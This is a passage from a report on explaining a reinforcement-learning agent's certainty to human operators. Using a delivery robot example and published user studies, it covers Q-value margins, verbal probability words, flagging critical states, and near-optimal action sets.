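The group given explanations in words did significantly better than the group given only the answer, but its lead over the Q-value group could be due to chance. Participants found the words significantly easier to understand than either the Q-values or the heat map. For overall satisfaction and completeness, the words had a significant advantage only over the heat map.

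The reasons people gave for their predictions are more informative about raw values than their scores are. Only 28% of the group shown Q-values used the kind of information those values provided, whereas 71% of the group given explanations in words used the kind of information in theirs. The Q-value group mostly reasoned from the position of the goal or from what the agent had done before, much like people who had seen no explanation. The screen stated that a higher value meant a more favourable path but gave no unit or range, so participants could not tell whether a difference of 0.18 was trivial or decisive. Each value was also an average along a whole path, so the difference was not the margin by which the agent preferred its action. Alabdulkarim and colleagues did not ask participants how close the choice was.

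With a different team, task and measure, this study supports the finding of 2022 that non-experts get little from raw Q-values.

### What "likely" means to different readers

A builder could avoid figures and write that one route is "likely" to be faster, but people disagree about what such words mean. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 people to read sentences from US intelligence reports and say what percentages the writers had in mind. For "likely", the average answer was 73%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. If the answers followed a bell curve, about a third of readers would have put it below 60% or above 86%. Answers for "unlikely" varied more, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

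In the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of answers ran from 65% to 75% for "likely" and from 60% to 75% for "probable". The ranges were narrower for phrases that refer to an even chance, at 55% to 60% for "better than even" and exactly 50% for "about even".

People do not even agree on which of two phrases is stronger. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports a quiz with over 5,000 volunteers, whose data he released in 2026. The volunteers split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveys a higher probability. Their interpretations varied most for "realistic possibility", which officially means 40% to 50% in British intelligence reports. Kucharski explains in *CAPphrase* that each volunteer compared ten pairs of phrases, one of them a repeat, and gave percentages for 19 phrases. Some volunteers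 contradicted themselves on the repeated pair.

Wintle and colleagues also tested ways to show readers the official range that intelligence agencies give each phrase, such as 55% to 80% for "likely". When readers saw only the words, the ranges they gave overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. Putting the official range in brackets after the word raised this to 66%. A pop-up or a link to a table raised it only to about 40%, and fewer than half of the people who had either one used it. In an earlier experiment with climate reports, brackets also worked better than a separate table.

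All of this research concerns the chance that something will happen, so it does not show how people interpret "slightly better", which describes a difference in value. There is little reason to expect people to agree more on such phrases, since "slightly faster" could mean 12 seconds to one operator and four minutes to another. Here too, it is safest to put the amount next to the word.

### Sentences for states A and B

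Suppose the best route in each state is Canal Street and the second best is Mill Road. The table gives four ways to describe the choice.

| Wording | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | "Canal Street has the highest value, 10.0." | "Canal Street has the highest value, 10.0." |
| Both values | "Canal Street has a value of 10.0 and Mill Road 9.8." | "Canal Street has a value of 10.0 and Mill Road 6.0." |
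| Closeness | "Canal Street and Mill Road take about the same time (12 seconds apart). The other routes take at least 6 minutes longer." | "Canal Street is clearly faster than the next-best route, Mill Road (by 4 minutes)." |
| Closeness and estimate uncertainty | "Canal Street and Mill Road take about the same time. All five estimates put them within 20 seconds of each other." | "Canal Street may be about 4 minutes faster than Mill Road, but the estimates disagree, from 9 minutes faster to 1 minute slower. Check the route if the parcel is urgent." |

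The sentence that names only the winning action is the same in both states, so the operator can't tell from it how close the values were. The sentence with both values differs between the states, but an operator can judge the gap between the values only by knowing that a point is worth a minute. Converting the values to journey times solves that problem.

The plain statement of closeness saves the operator from doing the subtraction and is the easiest to act on in A. In B it is the most misleading of the four, because "clearly faster" sounds settled even though one of the five networks ranks Mill Road first. A builder should use it only where the networks agree. Where they disagree, the longer sentence is worth the extra reading time because it explains what the operator should do about the doubt.

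The last sentence for A leaves out the journey time because the networks' estimates of it vary much more than their estimates of the difference between the two routes. If the operator needs an arrival time, the tool should give it separately, with its own range.

"About the same" also needs a fixed meaning throughout the tool, such as a difference of less than 30 seconds. The builder should set this limit by asking operators what difference they would ignore. The wording will change abruptly at any limit, here between 29 and 31 seconds, but the figure in brackets lets the operator see how little has changed.

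In the last sentence for B, "Four of the five estimates favour Canal Street" is better supported than "Canal Street is 80% likely to be faster", and about as short. The 80% would come from a vote among five networks, which is not a calibrated probability.

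## Choosing which decisions to flag

A delivery robot that decides once a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour. No operator can read even a short sentence about each, so a tool has to select which ones to show. It can draw the operator's attention to a decision as it happens, or compile a summary beforehand for someone deciding whether to use the robot.

### What to select for

An operator who can take the controls mostly needs to know about decisions where a bad choice would have serious consequences. Near ties are more useful to an operator with preferences that the reward leaves out, because those preferences could decide the choice. But many near ties don't matter. In state C the robot loses at most 18 seconds whichever route it takes, and a tool that flagged every such state would interrupt the operator constantly.

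A tool can also flag decisions with high estimate uncertainty, such as the one at the new underpass, where the operator should check the robot's choice. *I Don't Think So* (2021) presents a similar method, which compares two agents by showing states where they disagree about what to do. A builder could apply the same idea to the networks in an ensemble. The tool would then flag state B, because one of the five networks ranks the routes in the opposite order.

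The remaining option is to show certainty only on request. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a tool that lets users query an agent's behaviour, and compares it with a fixed video summary in a fault-finding task. Showing certainty on request keeps the screen clear, but it works better for providing detail than for warning users, because they have to suspect something before they ask.

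### One rule on three states

Suppose the tool flags a decision whenever the best route is at least 3 minutes better than the worst. It then flags both A and B but not C, although A is a near tie and B is a clear choice.

Whether this is a fault depends on how the operator uses the flag. An operator about to steer the robot by hand needs the warning in both states, because a careless turn could add eight minutes in either. An operator who only wants to know whether the robot rated one action clearly above the rest can't tell from the flag. The simplest fix is to use best minus worst to decide whether to flag, and the margin to decide what the message says. In state A, the message could be "Two routes are equally fast; avoid the other two."

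A fixed threshold, such as 3 minutes, may flag nothing all day or may flag half of all decisions. Always flagging the top 5% gives the operator a predictable workload, but on a quiet day it will flag decisions that hardly matter.

### Critical states

Huang and colleagues gave the best-known version of this kind of selection in 2018. They call a state critical when it is very important to take a certain action there, and they define this in two ways. If the agent has Q-values, a state is critical when

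max Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over all actions > t

where t is a threshold that the builder sets. The left-hand side is what the agent expects to lose by acting at random. If the agent outputs action probabilities, a state is critical when the entropy of those probabilities is below a threshold, which means that the policy strongly prefers a few actions.

The two definitions can disagree, as the robot's three states show. The entropies are normalised and use a temperature of 1.

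| Rule | A | B | C | States flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst above 3 | 8 | 8 | 0.3 | A and B |
| Best minus average above 3 | 3.55 | 4.5 | 0.15 | A and B |
| Entropy below 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.00 | B |
| Margin above 3 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.1 | B |
| Margin below 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.1 | A and C |

Subtracting the average separates A from B a little, but any threshold below 3.55 flags both. It also lets one very bad option inflate the score. Suppose C had a fifth route, down the flight of steps, with a value of −90. Its score would jump from 0.15 to about 20, making it look far more critical than B, although the robot would still have four equally good routes.

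The average has a clear advantage over the margin because it works for continuous actions. Huang and colleagues trained a simulated car whose only action was to change its steering angle by a value from −1 to 1. They divided that range evenly into 200 possible actions and computed a Q-value for each. With steps that small, the margin would be close to zero everywhere, but the average hardly changes if the range is divided into 400 actions instead.

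### The two user studies of 2018

Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether seeing an agent's critical states helps people decide when to trust it. They first ran a study with 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using the video game *Pong*, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. The researchers composed sets of states by hand, rather than taking them from a trained agent, so that each set had at most one kind of error. One set was correct. The others left out a state that mattered, included a state that didn't (in a weak and a strong version), or showed the paddle making the wrong move. A sixth group saw no states and only read that the policy wins 95% of the time.

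Participants rated how much they trusted the robot, whether they would deploy it and whether it needed their help. They also said whether they would take control in each of six game situations. Seeing a wrong move lowered all three ratings significantly compared with the correct set. Missing or superfluous critical states did not lower them significantly, although participants shown those sets tended to take control slightly more often (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who saw the correct set took control in the situations that mattered, even though they had watched the policy act correctly in similar ones.

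The main study used two trained policies for driving on a simulated highway. The stronger policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once per 700 time steps on average, while the weaker one had trained for 3,000 and crashed once per 640. Their crash rates were close, but the weaker policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the stronger one could handle. For each policy, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps, kept the most critical tenth, sorted those states into ten groups by similarity, and showed the most critical state from each group.

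Sixty people took part, again online, in three equal groups. One group saw the ten critical states of each policy, another watched a one-minute recording of each policy driving, and the third saw each policy act in randomly chosen states. Everyone then rated how much they trusted each policy and, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of which were critical.

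People who had seen critical states tended to trust the stronger policy more, but the difference on the general trust questions was not statistically significant. They were, however, significantly more inclined to take control from the weaker policy than from the stronger one (p = 0.001), and neither of the other groups made that distinction. People who saw random states also gave the two policies similar trust ratings.

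Across the seven critical situations, people who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take control of *either* policy than people in the other groups. Huang and colleagues interpret this as increased trust, combined with a better sense of which policy deserved it. The result deserves more caution than it usually gets, because the weaker policy failed in two of those situations, where less willingness to intervene could have been harmful. Participants said what they would do but did not drive, so the study can't show whether the display would have prevented crashes.

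### False positives in the weaker policy

Two of the weaker policy's critical states were *false positives*, states that its Q-values marked as high-stakes but a human driver would not. All of the stronger policy's critical states looked reasonable. Each policy's critical states were identified from its own Q-values, so a false positive means that those values are wrong. Including false positives in a summary shown before deployment is useful because a policy that is wrong about which states are critical may be wrong about other things.

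It's less clear that ordinary users notice superfluous critical states. In the *Pong* study, these barely affected trust. The weaker driving policy's critical states also showed simpler traffic on average, which may have put people off just as much. In a tool that flags decisions live, each superfluous critical state is a false alarm.

False negatives are harder to catch. If an agent's Q-values wrongly indicate that nothing is at stake in a state, a rule based on them won't flag it. Huang and colleagues expect the user to notice that a kind of state is missing from the ten examples and to take over when it comes up, and they acknowledge that this is a lot to expect. They also leave open whether people should trust a policy that performs well but has the wrong critical states. They suspect not, because such a policy will probably fail in situations outside its training.

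### Later tests of the same idea

Later researchers have tested similar selections but asked participants different questions. Many use HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018), which makes short videos of the states with the largest difference between the best and worst action. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still treats it as a standard benchmark. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared it with states sampled at random from the agent's runs. They asked participants which of two kinds of reward an agent prioritized, for example speed or keeping to the right-hand lane.

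The selected states helped significantly in the video game *Pacman*, with 159 participants, but not in a highway simulation with 127. The researchers used a different rule in *Pacman*, subtracting the second-best value instead of the worst, because several of the game's nine actions are redundant and always low in value. They suspect that the highway simulation offered too little variety of behaviour for the selection to matter. In both tasks, adding reward bars helped more than changing which states people saw.

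A large difference in value between two actions may also be hard to see on screen. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) showed people a simulated car's actual path next to the path it would have taken after its second-best action. When they chose states by the gap in Q-values, the car steered straight back after the deviation, so the two paths looked almost identical. They therefore let both paths run for seven steps and chose the states where the agent valued the two end points most differently. With these states, people who saw both the paths and reward bars judged 64% of the agent's preferences correctly, compared with 42% for the paths alone and 45% for the bars alone.

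*Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives figures on how well such a rule works as a live alarm, using the gap between the best and worst action scores. Just before the agent's death, this gap was among the highest 5% in only 22% of cases for an agent with Q-values and 47% for an agent with action probabilities. An operator who responded only to the top 5% would therefore have had no warning of most deaths.

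*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) converts the score into a safety margin that is easier to read, the number of random actions the agent could take before its loss would probably exceed a set limit. In the Atari game *Beamrider*, the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. Checking these decisions might therefore prevent about half of the losses, if the person checking notices the problem in time and knows a better action.

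### Summaries of certain and uncertain moments

Sequeira and Gervasio's tool ranks states by execution certainty, which is computed from how varied the agent's past actions were, and selects the most and least certain ones. It then records a clip of about five seconds around each chosen moment, with a fade at either end so that viewers can tell which part matters. Once a summary has its full four clips, the tool accepts a new one only if it makes the set more varied, as measured by the game score at each moment.

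Their 2020 study analysed answers from 77 people who watched three agents play *Frogger*. One agent played well and reached level 4.6 on average. Another could see cars from too far away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves. The third had received such a large penalty for drowning that it never crossed the river. Participants believed they were watching human players. Each saw six of eleven kinds of summary and said where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

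The table shows how far the answers were from the agents' real performance, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). The rows use two different distance measures, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Question | Certain moments | Uncertain moments | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the cautious agent spend its time? | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
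| Where does the cautious agent need practice? | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Does the good agent need help? | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Where does the good agent need practice? | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Showing only moments when the agent was certain gave people a badly wrong picture of the cautious agent, and showing only uncertain moments made them underestimate the good one. Mixing the two was a reasonable compromise but not always best, as the last row shows. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no single selection works for every agent. A more varied summary, with one clip of each of six types, also gave poor results overall, and half of its clips showed rare or uncertain situations.

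The researchers measured the need for "practice" by deaths in each part of the screen, but they left out lives lost to the move limit, which was how the cautious agent lost 70% of its lives.

The kind of summary had no significant effect on people's confidence in their answers. Those who saw a misleading selection were about as confident as those who saw a good one.

### Staying silent until the agent has something to say

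A live tool can also withhold its cues until it has evidence to support them. *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes OLIVE, an assistant that does this in extended reality, where a headset adds virtual objects to the user's view. The user defends a mothership by shooting enemy ships and sparing friendly ones. OLIVE estimates how likely each ship is to be a target from its appearance, the user's shots and electrical activity in the user's brain when their gaze lands on it. OLIVE is not a reinforcement-learning agent and has no Q-values, but it must also determine when to show a cue.

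OLIVE shows no cues while its belief is spread over many ships and none stands out, which it checks by comparing the belief at the 90th percentile with the median. Once the gap is large enough, ships above the median get faint cues that grow stronger with the belief, and the top four get full cues, such as a red outline or a line pointing out of view. The full cues depend on rank, so the fourth ship gets one even if its belief is much lower than the first ship's.

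In a replay of recorded games from 57 people, all four of OLIVE's highlights settled on real targets in 92 of 95 rounds, on average 28 seconds into a 90-second round. In live play with 46 people, they did so in 99.4% of rounds, but only after about 75 of 120 seconds.

The effect on players is less certain. People with the full version of OLIVE improved significantly, from about 9 targets per round at the start of the session to 13 at the end. Unaided players went from about 13 to 15, which was not a significant gain, but they shot more targets than the aided group at both points. Li and colleagues focus on improvement because absolute scores depend mostly on individual skill. In a third study, where the target type changed without warning mid-round, the aided group improved nearly three times as much as the unaided group and finished slightly ahead. Groups had only 8 to 13 people. Every version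 of OLIVE used the same silence rule, so the studies can't show whether silence itself helped.

Users can misread the absence of a flag. A player who sees no outline around a ship may conclude that the ship is friendly, when OLIVE's certainty is still too low for a recommendation. The mistake is more likely if the user also works with a tool that follows the opposite convention, like a delivery robot that flags only its uncertain decisions. A small permanent indicator, such as "no recommendation yet", would be an easy way to remove the ambiguity.

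OLIVE's cues can also be wrong after it starts showing them. Its rule measures how far some ships stand out in its own estimates, which is closer to a margin than to a check on those estimates. When the target type changed, OLIVE was not told to start again, and its full version took 54 seconds on average before its top four were reliable again. During that time it could confidently point at ships that had become friendly.

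### How a selection makes an agent look surer than it is

Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 decisions, of which 200 resemble A, 100 resemble B and 700 resemble C. A summary of the ten decisions with the largest margins would contain only states like B. At a temperature of 1, the robot's top action has a probability of 98% in each of these states, but an average probability of 41% across all 1,000 decisions. Although everything in the summary is accurate, a viewer would reasonably but wrongly conclude that one action is nearly always much more probable than the others.

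Errors in the Q-values make the bias worse. Just as an agent tends to choose actions that it overvalues, a summary of the largest margins tends to include decisions where the agent overestimates the margin. A builder should therefore compute the margins shown in a summary with networks that were not used to select those decisions.

A summary of near ties has the opposite bias and can make a capable agent look hesitant. Randomly chosen states would show confident and hesitant decisions in the right proportions, but in the 2018 driving study they did not help people tell the better policy from the worse one.

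It is better to keep the selection and explain how the tool made it. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding overall performance figures and a short description of what the clips represent. For the robot, one line above the summary would be enough: "These are 10 of the 100 clearest choices. In the other 900, the second-best route was at most 12 seconds slower."

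## Offering the nearly tied actions as a set

A tool can list every action that is nearly as good as the best one and let the user choose, instead of describing how close the choice was. In state A it would list Canal Street and Mill Road, in state B only Canal Street, and in state C all four routes. The operator has no percentage or bar to interpret, and can consider things the reward leaves out, such as the school that lets out at three o'clock.

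In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, Milani Fard and Pineau (2014; first published in 2011) give two reasons to include an action in such an *action set*. The first is that the action is nearly as good as the best one. The second is that the estimates are uncertain. If the data are too sparse to show which action is best, the set should include every action that might be.

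These grounds can produce different sets for the same state. In B, Canal Street leads by four minutes on average, so it is the only route in the set on the first ground. The second ground adds Mill Road because one of the five networks ranks it first. An operator who sees two routes needs to know whether they are about equally fast or it is uncertain which is faster, so the list needs a heading that states this. Milani Fard and Pineau developed methods only for the first kind of set, which the rest of this section covers.

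### Small losses add up

Tang and colleagues show why the obvious rule, offering any action whose Q-value is within, say, 5% of the best, goes wrong when the user makes several choices in a row. Each Q-value is calculated as if every later choice will be the best one, but a user who picks freely from each set may choose something slightly worse every time.

Suppose the robot is ten minutes from the customer and has five junctions to pass, two minutes apart. At each junction it can take the direct street or a parallel one that takes 30 seconds longer. The table gives the value of each option, assuming the delivery earns 20 points and there is no discounting.

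| Junction | Direct street | Lowest value allowed (95%) | Parallel street, if later choices are the best | Parallel street, if later choices are the worst allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 14 | 13.3 | 13.5 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.2 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 18 | 17.1 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The obvious rule compares the third and fourth columns and includes the parallel street in the set at all five junctions. An operator who takes it every time arrives 2.5 minutes late, with a return of 7.5. That is 25% below the best return, although no single choice reduced the return by more than 5%.

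Tang and colleagues use the last column instead. Their rule for the set π(s) in state s is

π(s) = {a : Q^π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ)V*(s)}

V*(s) is the value of state s if the user always picks the best action, and ζ is the share of that value the builder is willing to give up. Q^π(s, a) is the value of action a if the user afterwards always picks the worst action the sets allow. The parallel street passes the test at the fifth junction but fails it at the fourth, because the operator might lose 30 seconds there and another 30 at the fifth. The tool therefore offers a choice only at the last junction, and the worst possible trip has a return of 9.5, exactly 5% below the best.

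This makes it harder to use the size of the set as a sign of the agent's certainty. The parallel street is 30 seconds slower at every junction, yet the tool lists one street at the first four junctions and two at the fifth. A set with one action may mean that the choice was clear, or only that later choices have used up the allowance.

Milani Fard and Pineau describe the same competition between states. In one of their examples, two collections of sets each stay within the limit but exceed it when combined, so someone has to decide in which states the user gets a choice. Their algorithms search for the collection with the most actions in total. This requires a model of the environment, and the search's running time grows exponentially, though it can still handle a few hundred state-action pairs.

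### Learning the value of a set

The method of Tang and colleagues needs no model. Ordinary Q-learning first estimates V*. A second round of learning then estimates the worst-case values with the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ min Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the step size and the minimum runs over the actions currently in the set for the next state, s′. Ordinary Q-learning would use the maximum over all actions there. The program rebuilds the set for s′ from its latest estimates at each step, and if the set is empty it uses the ordinary maximum.

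Tang and colleagues prove that if the agent can never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative, exactly one collection of sets satisfies the rule, and the learning converges to it under the usual conditions for Q-learning. A user who picks any listed action in every state can then expect at least 1 − ζ times the best possible value.

Loops can make the rule contradict itself. In one of the paper's examples, with ζ at 0.2, an agent one step from its goal can also step back. Stepping back has a value of 0.81, because the agent can then return, and the rule allows any action with a value of at least 0.8. But once the set includes stepping back, a user might choose it every time and never reach the goal. Its worst-case value is then zero, so the rule excludes it.

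The delivery robot breaks the other condition because it loses a point for every minute. If we add a junction two minutes before the first, the best value there is 8, and 95% of that is 7.6. The direct street, followed by the worst trip that the sets allow, is worth 7.5. Even the best action fails the test, so the set is empty.

Tang and colleagues express the limit as a share of the state's value because the same loss can matter more for one hospital patient than for another. A loss of five points might be acceptable for a patient whose state has a value of 90, but it would be half of what remains for a patient at 10. For other tasks a share can be a poor choice, because the loss it allows changes with the points for a delivery. If a delivery earned 120 points instead of 20, an allowance of 5% in B would be 5.5 minutes, and Mill Road would count as nearly equivalent although it is four minutes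 slower.

A fixed allowance in minutes avoids this problem and still limits the total loss. Tang and colleagues show that if every listed action is within ε of the best, assuming the best choices are made afterwards, the user loses at most ε/(1 − γ) overall. With γ at 0.99, that is 100 times the allowance for one decision. The robot doesn't discount, so its limit is the allowance multiplied by the number of choices the operator makes. With an allowance of 30 seconds, ten choices lose at most five minutes.

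### Results in simulation and on patient records

In simulation, Tang and colleagues tested the method on *FrozenLake*, a standard task where a character crosses a grid without falling into the water. They added small rewards so that the alternative routes differed slightly in value. On the 8×8 grid, the method found several routes to the goal and stayed within the limit. For ζ below 0.04, the obvious rule exceeded the limit and offered only slightly more choice. A more cautious rule, which assumes that the user will later lose the full allowance, never offered a second action. On other tasks with loops, the method worked for small values of ζ but could fail to converge for larger ones.

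The records came from 20,940 intensive care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that leads to organ failure. Every four hours the agent chose one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death in hospital. With ζ at 0.05, half the states had more than one treatment in the set.

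Nobody can rerun a patient's stay with a different treatment, so the researchers estimated the value of the sets from held-out records. One estimation method gave 84.3 for the sets and 91.6 for always recommending the single best treatment, a loss of 8%. The other gave 89.7 and 92.2, a loss of 3%. These figures provide little evidence about the guarantee, which doesn't cover tasks with negative rewards, such as this one. They were also calculated for a user who spreads nearly all choices over the listed treatments, whereas the guarantee is for a user who always picks the worst of them.

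Many of the sets looked sensible, with neighbouring doses of the same drug listed together. But some combined very high doses of both treatments with no treatment at all. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that both options led to similar outcomes. Sparse data could also be the reason, since a treatment needed only five records in a state to be eligible, and estimates from so few cases can be close by chance. A clinician would respond very differently to these two explanations but couldn't tell from the set which one applied.

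Healthier patients had more treatments to choose from on average. Tang and colleagues think the choice matters less when a patient is stable. The rule may also account for part of the pattern, because a 5% margin allows a loss of 4.5 points from a value of 90 but only one point from a value of 20.

No clinicians used the system in this study. A critical care physician who co-wrote the paper helped interpret the sets, which checks whether they make medical sense but not whether doctors would choose well from them.

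### Highlighted words in a web game

Milani Fard and Pineau tested action sets on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk rather than on doctors, because they considered medical studies too costly and difficult to organise. The participants played a game on a version of Wikipedia for schools. Each player got a target word, such as "marriage", and had ten clicks to reach as many pages containing it as possible. Clicking any word started a search, and the game opened one of the top eight results at random.

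The researchers built a model of the game from 200,000 recorded moves by a computer player. The model's states were 20 topics, and its actions were 20 groups of keywords. One group of people played unaided. Another saw highlights on the words in a near-optimal set, with an allowance of 10%, and could still click any other word. The table gives the average number of pages found, with the p-value for the difference between the two groups of people.

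| Target word | Computer alone | People alone | People with highlights | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

The researchers used seven target words but collected enough data for only four. Highlights helped significantly for three of those four. The exception was "animal", where the computer did much worse than unaided people and so had little to contribute.

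The experiment shows that hints from a reasonably good model can help, but it can't show that people benefited from being offered a *set* of actions, because no group saw highlights for only the best action. Even highlighting one action would have marked a group of keywords, so players would still have had several words to choose from.

### When users can ignore the list

The guarantees hold only if the user stays within the set, and players of the web game were free to leave it. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that good advice can lower people's scores when they follow it only some of the time. In its example, going right twice earns 1 point, going right and then left loses 1, and going left at the start earns 0.5. A novice who always starts by going left therefore earns 0.5. An assistant recommends the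 best plan, which is to go right both times. If the novice accepts 30% of the suggestions, and otherwise goes left at the start and picks at random after a right turn, the average falls to 0.44. The advice raises the average above 0.5 only if the novice accepts more than half of the suggestions.

Dieckow and Murena address this by estimating how the user behaves and recommending what works best given that behaviour. They tested this only on simulated users. This matters for a list of routes because an action may be nearly tied if the agent makes the later choices but much worse if the operator does.

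### The wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, avoid the problem of ignored advice by blocking every action outside the set. People then don't have to judge when to trust the agent, because the size of the set fixes how much freedom they have. At each decision, the system builds the set as follows:

1. It takes the agent's valuation of every action and rescales the valuations so that they run from 0 to 1.
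2. It draws a small random number and adds it to every score except the best one.
3. It admits the best action and every action whose score is now within ε of the best.

The person can take any action when ε is 1, but at 0 the set contains little besides the agent's top-ranked action, so the agent effectively decides.

The random boost comes from the positive half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it stays below 0.02 about 95% of the time. It makes the average reward change gradually as ε changes, so results for one value of ε also provide information about nearby values. But it also means the same state can produce two actions on one occasion and one on the next. If users are meant to interpret the set, the tool should therefore leave out the boost once ε is fixed.

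The search for the best ε relies on this gradual change. People first play several games at the midpoint of each of two intervals, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. The search then drops any interval that scored clearly below the best, halves the others and repeats with more games per interval. On the scores recorded in the study, it came closer to the best ε than an even search over 100 intervals with the same number of games. But the paper's example run allowed 30,000 games, too many for a company with a few dozen operators.

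To test the system, Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people online to play ten games each. The game shows a forest of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and fire may spread from the others to their neighbours. The agent was a deep Q-network trained on the same game. Burning tiles outside the set appeared faded, and players couldn't select them.

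At the best ε, people with support earned 29.65% more reward than people without it and 2.31% more than the agent playing alone. The reward counts burning tiles as losses, so the percentages presumably describe how much smaller the losses were. Results were best with ε at around 0.08 to 0.12, and both differences were statistically significant in that range.

Most of the larger gain must come from the agent, which did far better alone than unaided people did. The smaller gain is more interesting because it is what people added by choosing within the set. But it is modest and comes from a single toy game, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

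The study is evidence that sets can improve decisions, but it doesn't show that people read the size of a set as certainty. Straitouri and colleagues don't report asking participants how certain the agent was. Participants also played their ten games with several values of ε, so three tiles might be selectable in one game because the actions were nearly tied and in the next because ε was set to allow more tiles. All supported players were blocked from choosing some tiles, so the study can't show how well they would have done if the same tiles had been highlighted and the rest left available.

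The search also selects ε based on reward, so the result may not match what an operator would call a near tie. If operators choose poorly from the set, the search will tend to pick a small ε, which leaves out actions that are nearly as good as the best one.

### How scaling can hide a tie

The wildfire method first rescales the action values, and how it does this matters a great deal if a tool is supposed to show how close those values are. Straitouri and colleagues use "min-max normalization", which subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range. They don't specify whether the lowest and highest values come from the actions in the current state or from all states in the task. The table shows how each version affects the robot's routes with ε at 0.1 and no random boost. For the all-states version, the range is fixed at 2 to 10.

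| State | Scores scaled within the state | Routes listed | Scores on a fixed range | Routes listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.975, 0.25, 0 | 2 | 1, 0.975, 0.25, 0 | 2 |
| B | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 1 |
| C | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1 | 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 | 4 |

Scaling the values within each state takes away the operator's choice in C, leaving only one route, as in B. This happens for the same reason as with the range-scaled margin. The worst action always scores 0, so it can't enter the set unless ε is close to 1.

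This does almost no harm in a tool meant to raise the score, because it hardly matters which route the robot takes in C. Scaling within the state could therefore do well in a test like the wildfire game and still hide the ties that users would want to know about.

A single extreme value can also make a fixed range too wide. If one flight of steps somewhere in the city has a value of −90, the range grows to 100, and an ε of 0.1 covers ten minutes. All four routes would then appear in A, B and C.

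For the robot, it is better to skip the scaling and set the allowance as a length of time. With 30 seconds per decision, the tool lists two routes in A, one in B and four in C. It should merge duplicates before listing routes, or two lanes of Canal Street will appear as two options. The builder also has to work out how much time the allowance could add over a whole trip, and can reduce the allowance if the total is too high.

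An interface could show several allowances side by side, as Milani Fard and Pineau did in their work on depression treatment. Using data from a trial with over 4,000 patients, they listed the near-optimal treatments for each level of severity at each allowance. In the second step of treatment, patients with the mildest symptoms had one option at allowances of 0 and 1%, two at 1.5% and four at 2%. A doctor could use the columns with smaller allowances to rely more on the system, and those with larger ones to rely more on their own judgement.

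The same layout would show the robot's operator how close each alternative came to the best route. One column would list the routes within 30 seconds of the best, and another would list those within five minutes. Case A would have two routes in both columns, case B would have one in the first and two in the second, and case C would have four in both. Mill Road would appear in both columns in A but only in the second in B, so the operator would see that it is nearly equal to the best route in A and a noticeable detour in B.

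## Testing how people read certainty cues and act on them

People can do well with a certainty cue without understanding it. Players in the wildfire game scored better when they could choose only from the agent's action set, but the researchers do not report asking them what the size of the set meant. A builder who wants to know whether a cue works has to test separately whether people can tell if a choice was close (comprehension), whether they can say what the agent will do in a new situation (prediction), and whether they follow the agent where it is right and override it where it is wrong (appropriate reliance).

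In the delivery robot example, an operator can pass one test and fail another. An operator who always predicts that the robot will take Canal Street is right in both state A and state B, even without noticing that Mill Road is 12 seconds slower in one and four minutes slower in the other. A second operator may read both margins correctly but then follow the robot in B without checking, although one of the five networks ranks Mill Road first.

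### Asking people whether a choice was close

No study appears to have asked people directly how close a reinforcement-learning agent's choice was. This conclusion is based on a small search of preprints that left out psychology, human-factors and medical journals, so such a study may exist there.

Researchers usually ask questions that participants can answer correctly without knowing how close any single decision was. In *RACCER* (2023), participants studied ten of an agent's decisions with explanations, then predicted its action in ten states without explanations. Amitai and colleagues asked participants which of two kinds of reward an agent preferred. Participants in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) gave an agent feedback and then compared its old policy with the updated one. Sequeira and Gervasio built some of their video summaries from moments when the agent was certain or uncertain,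 but asked about its strengths and weaknesses.

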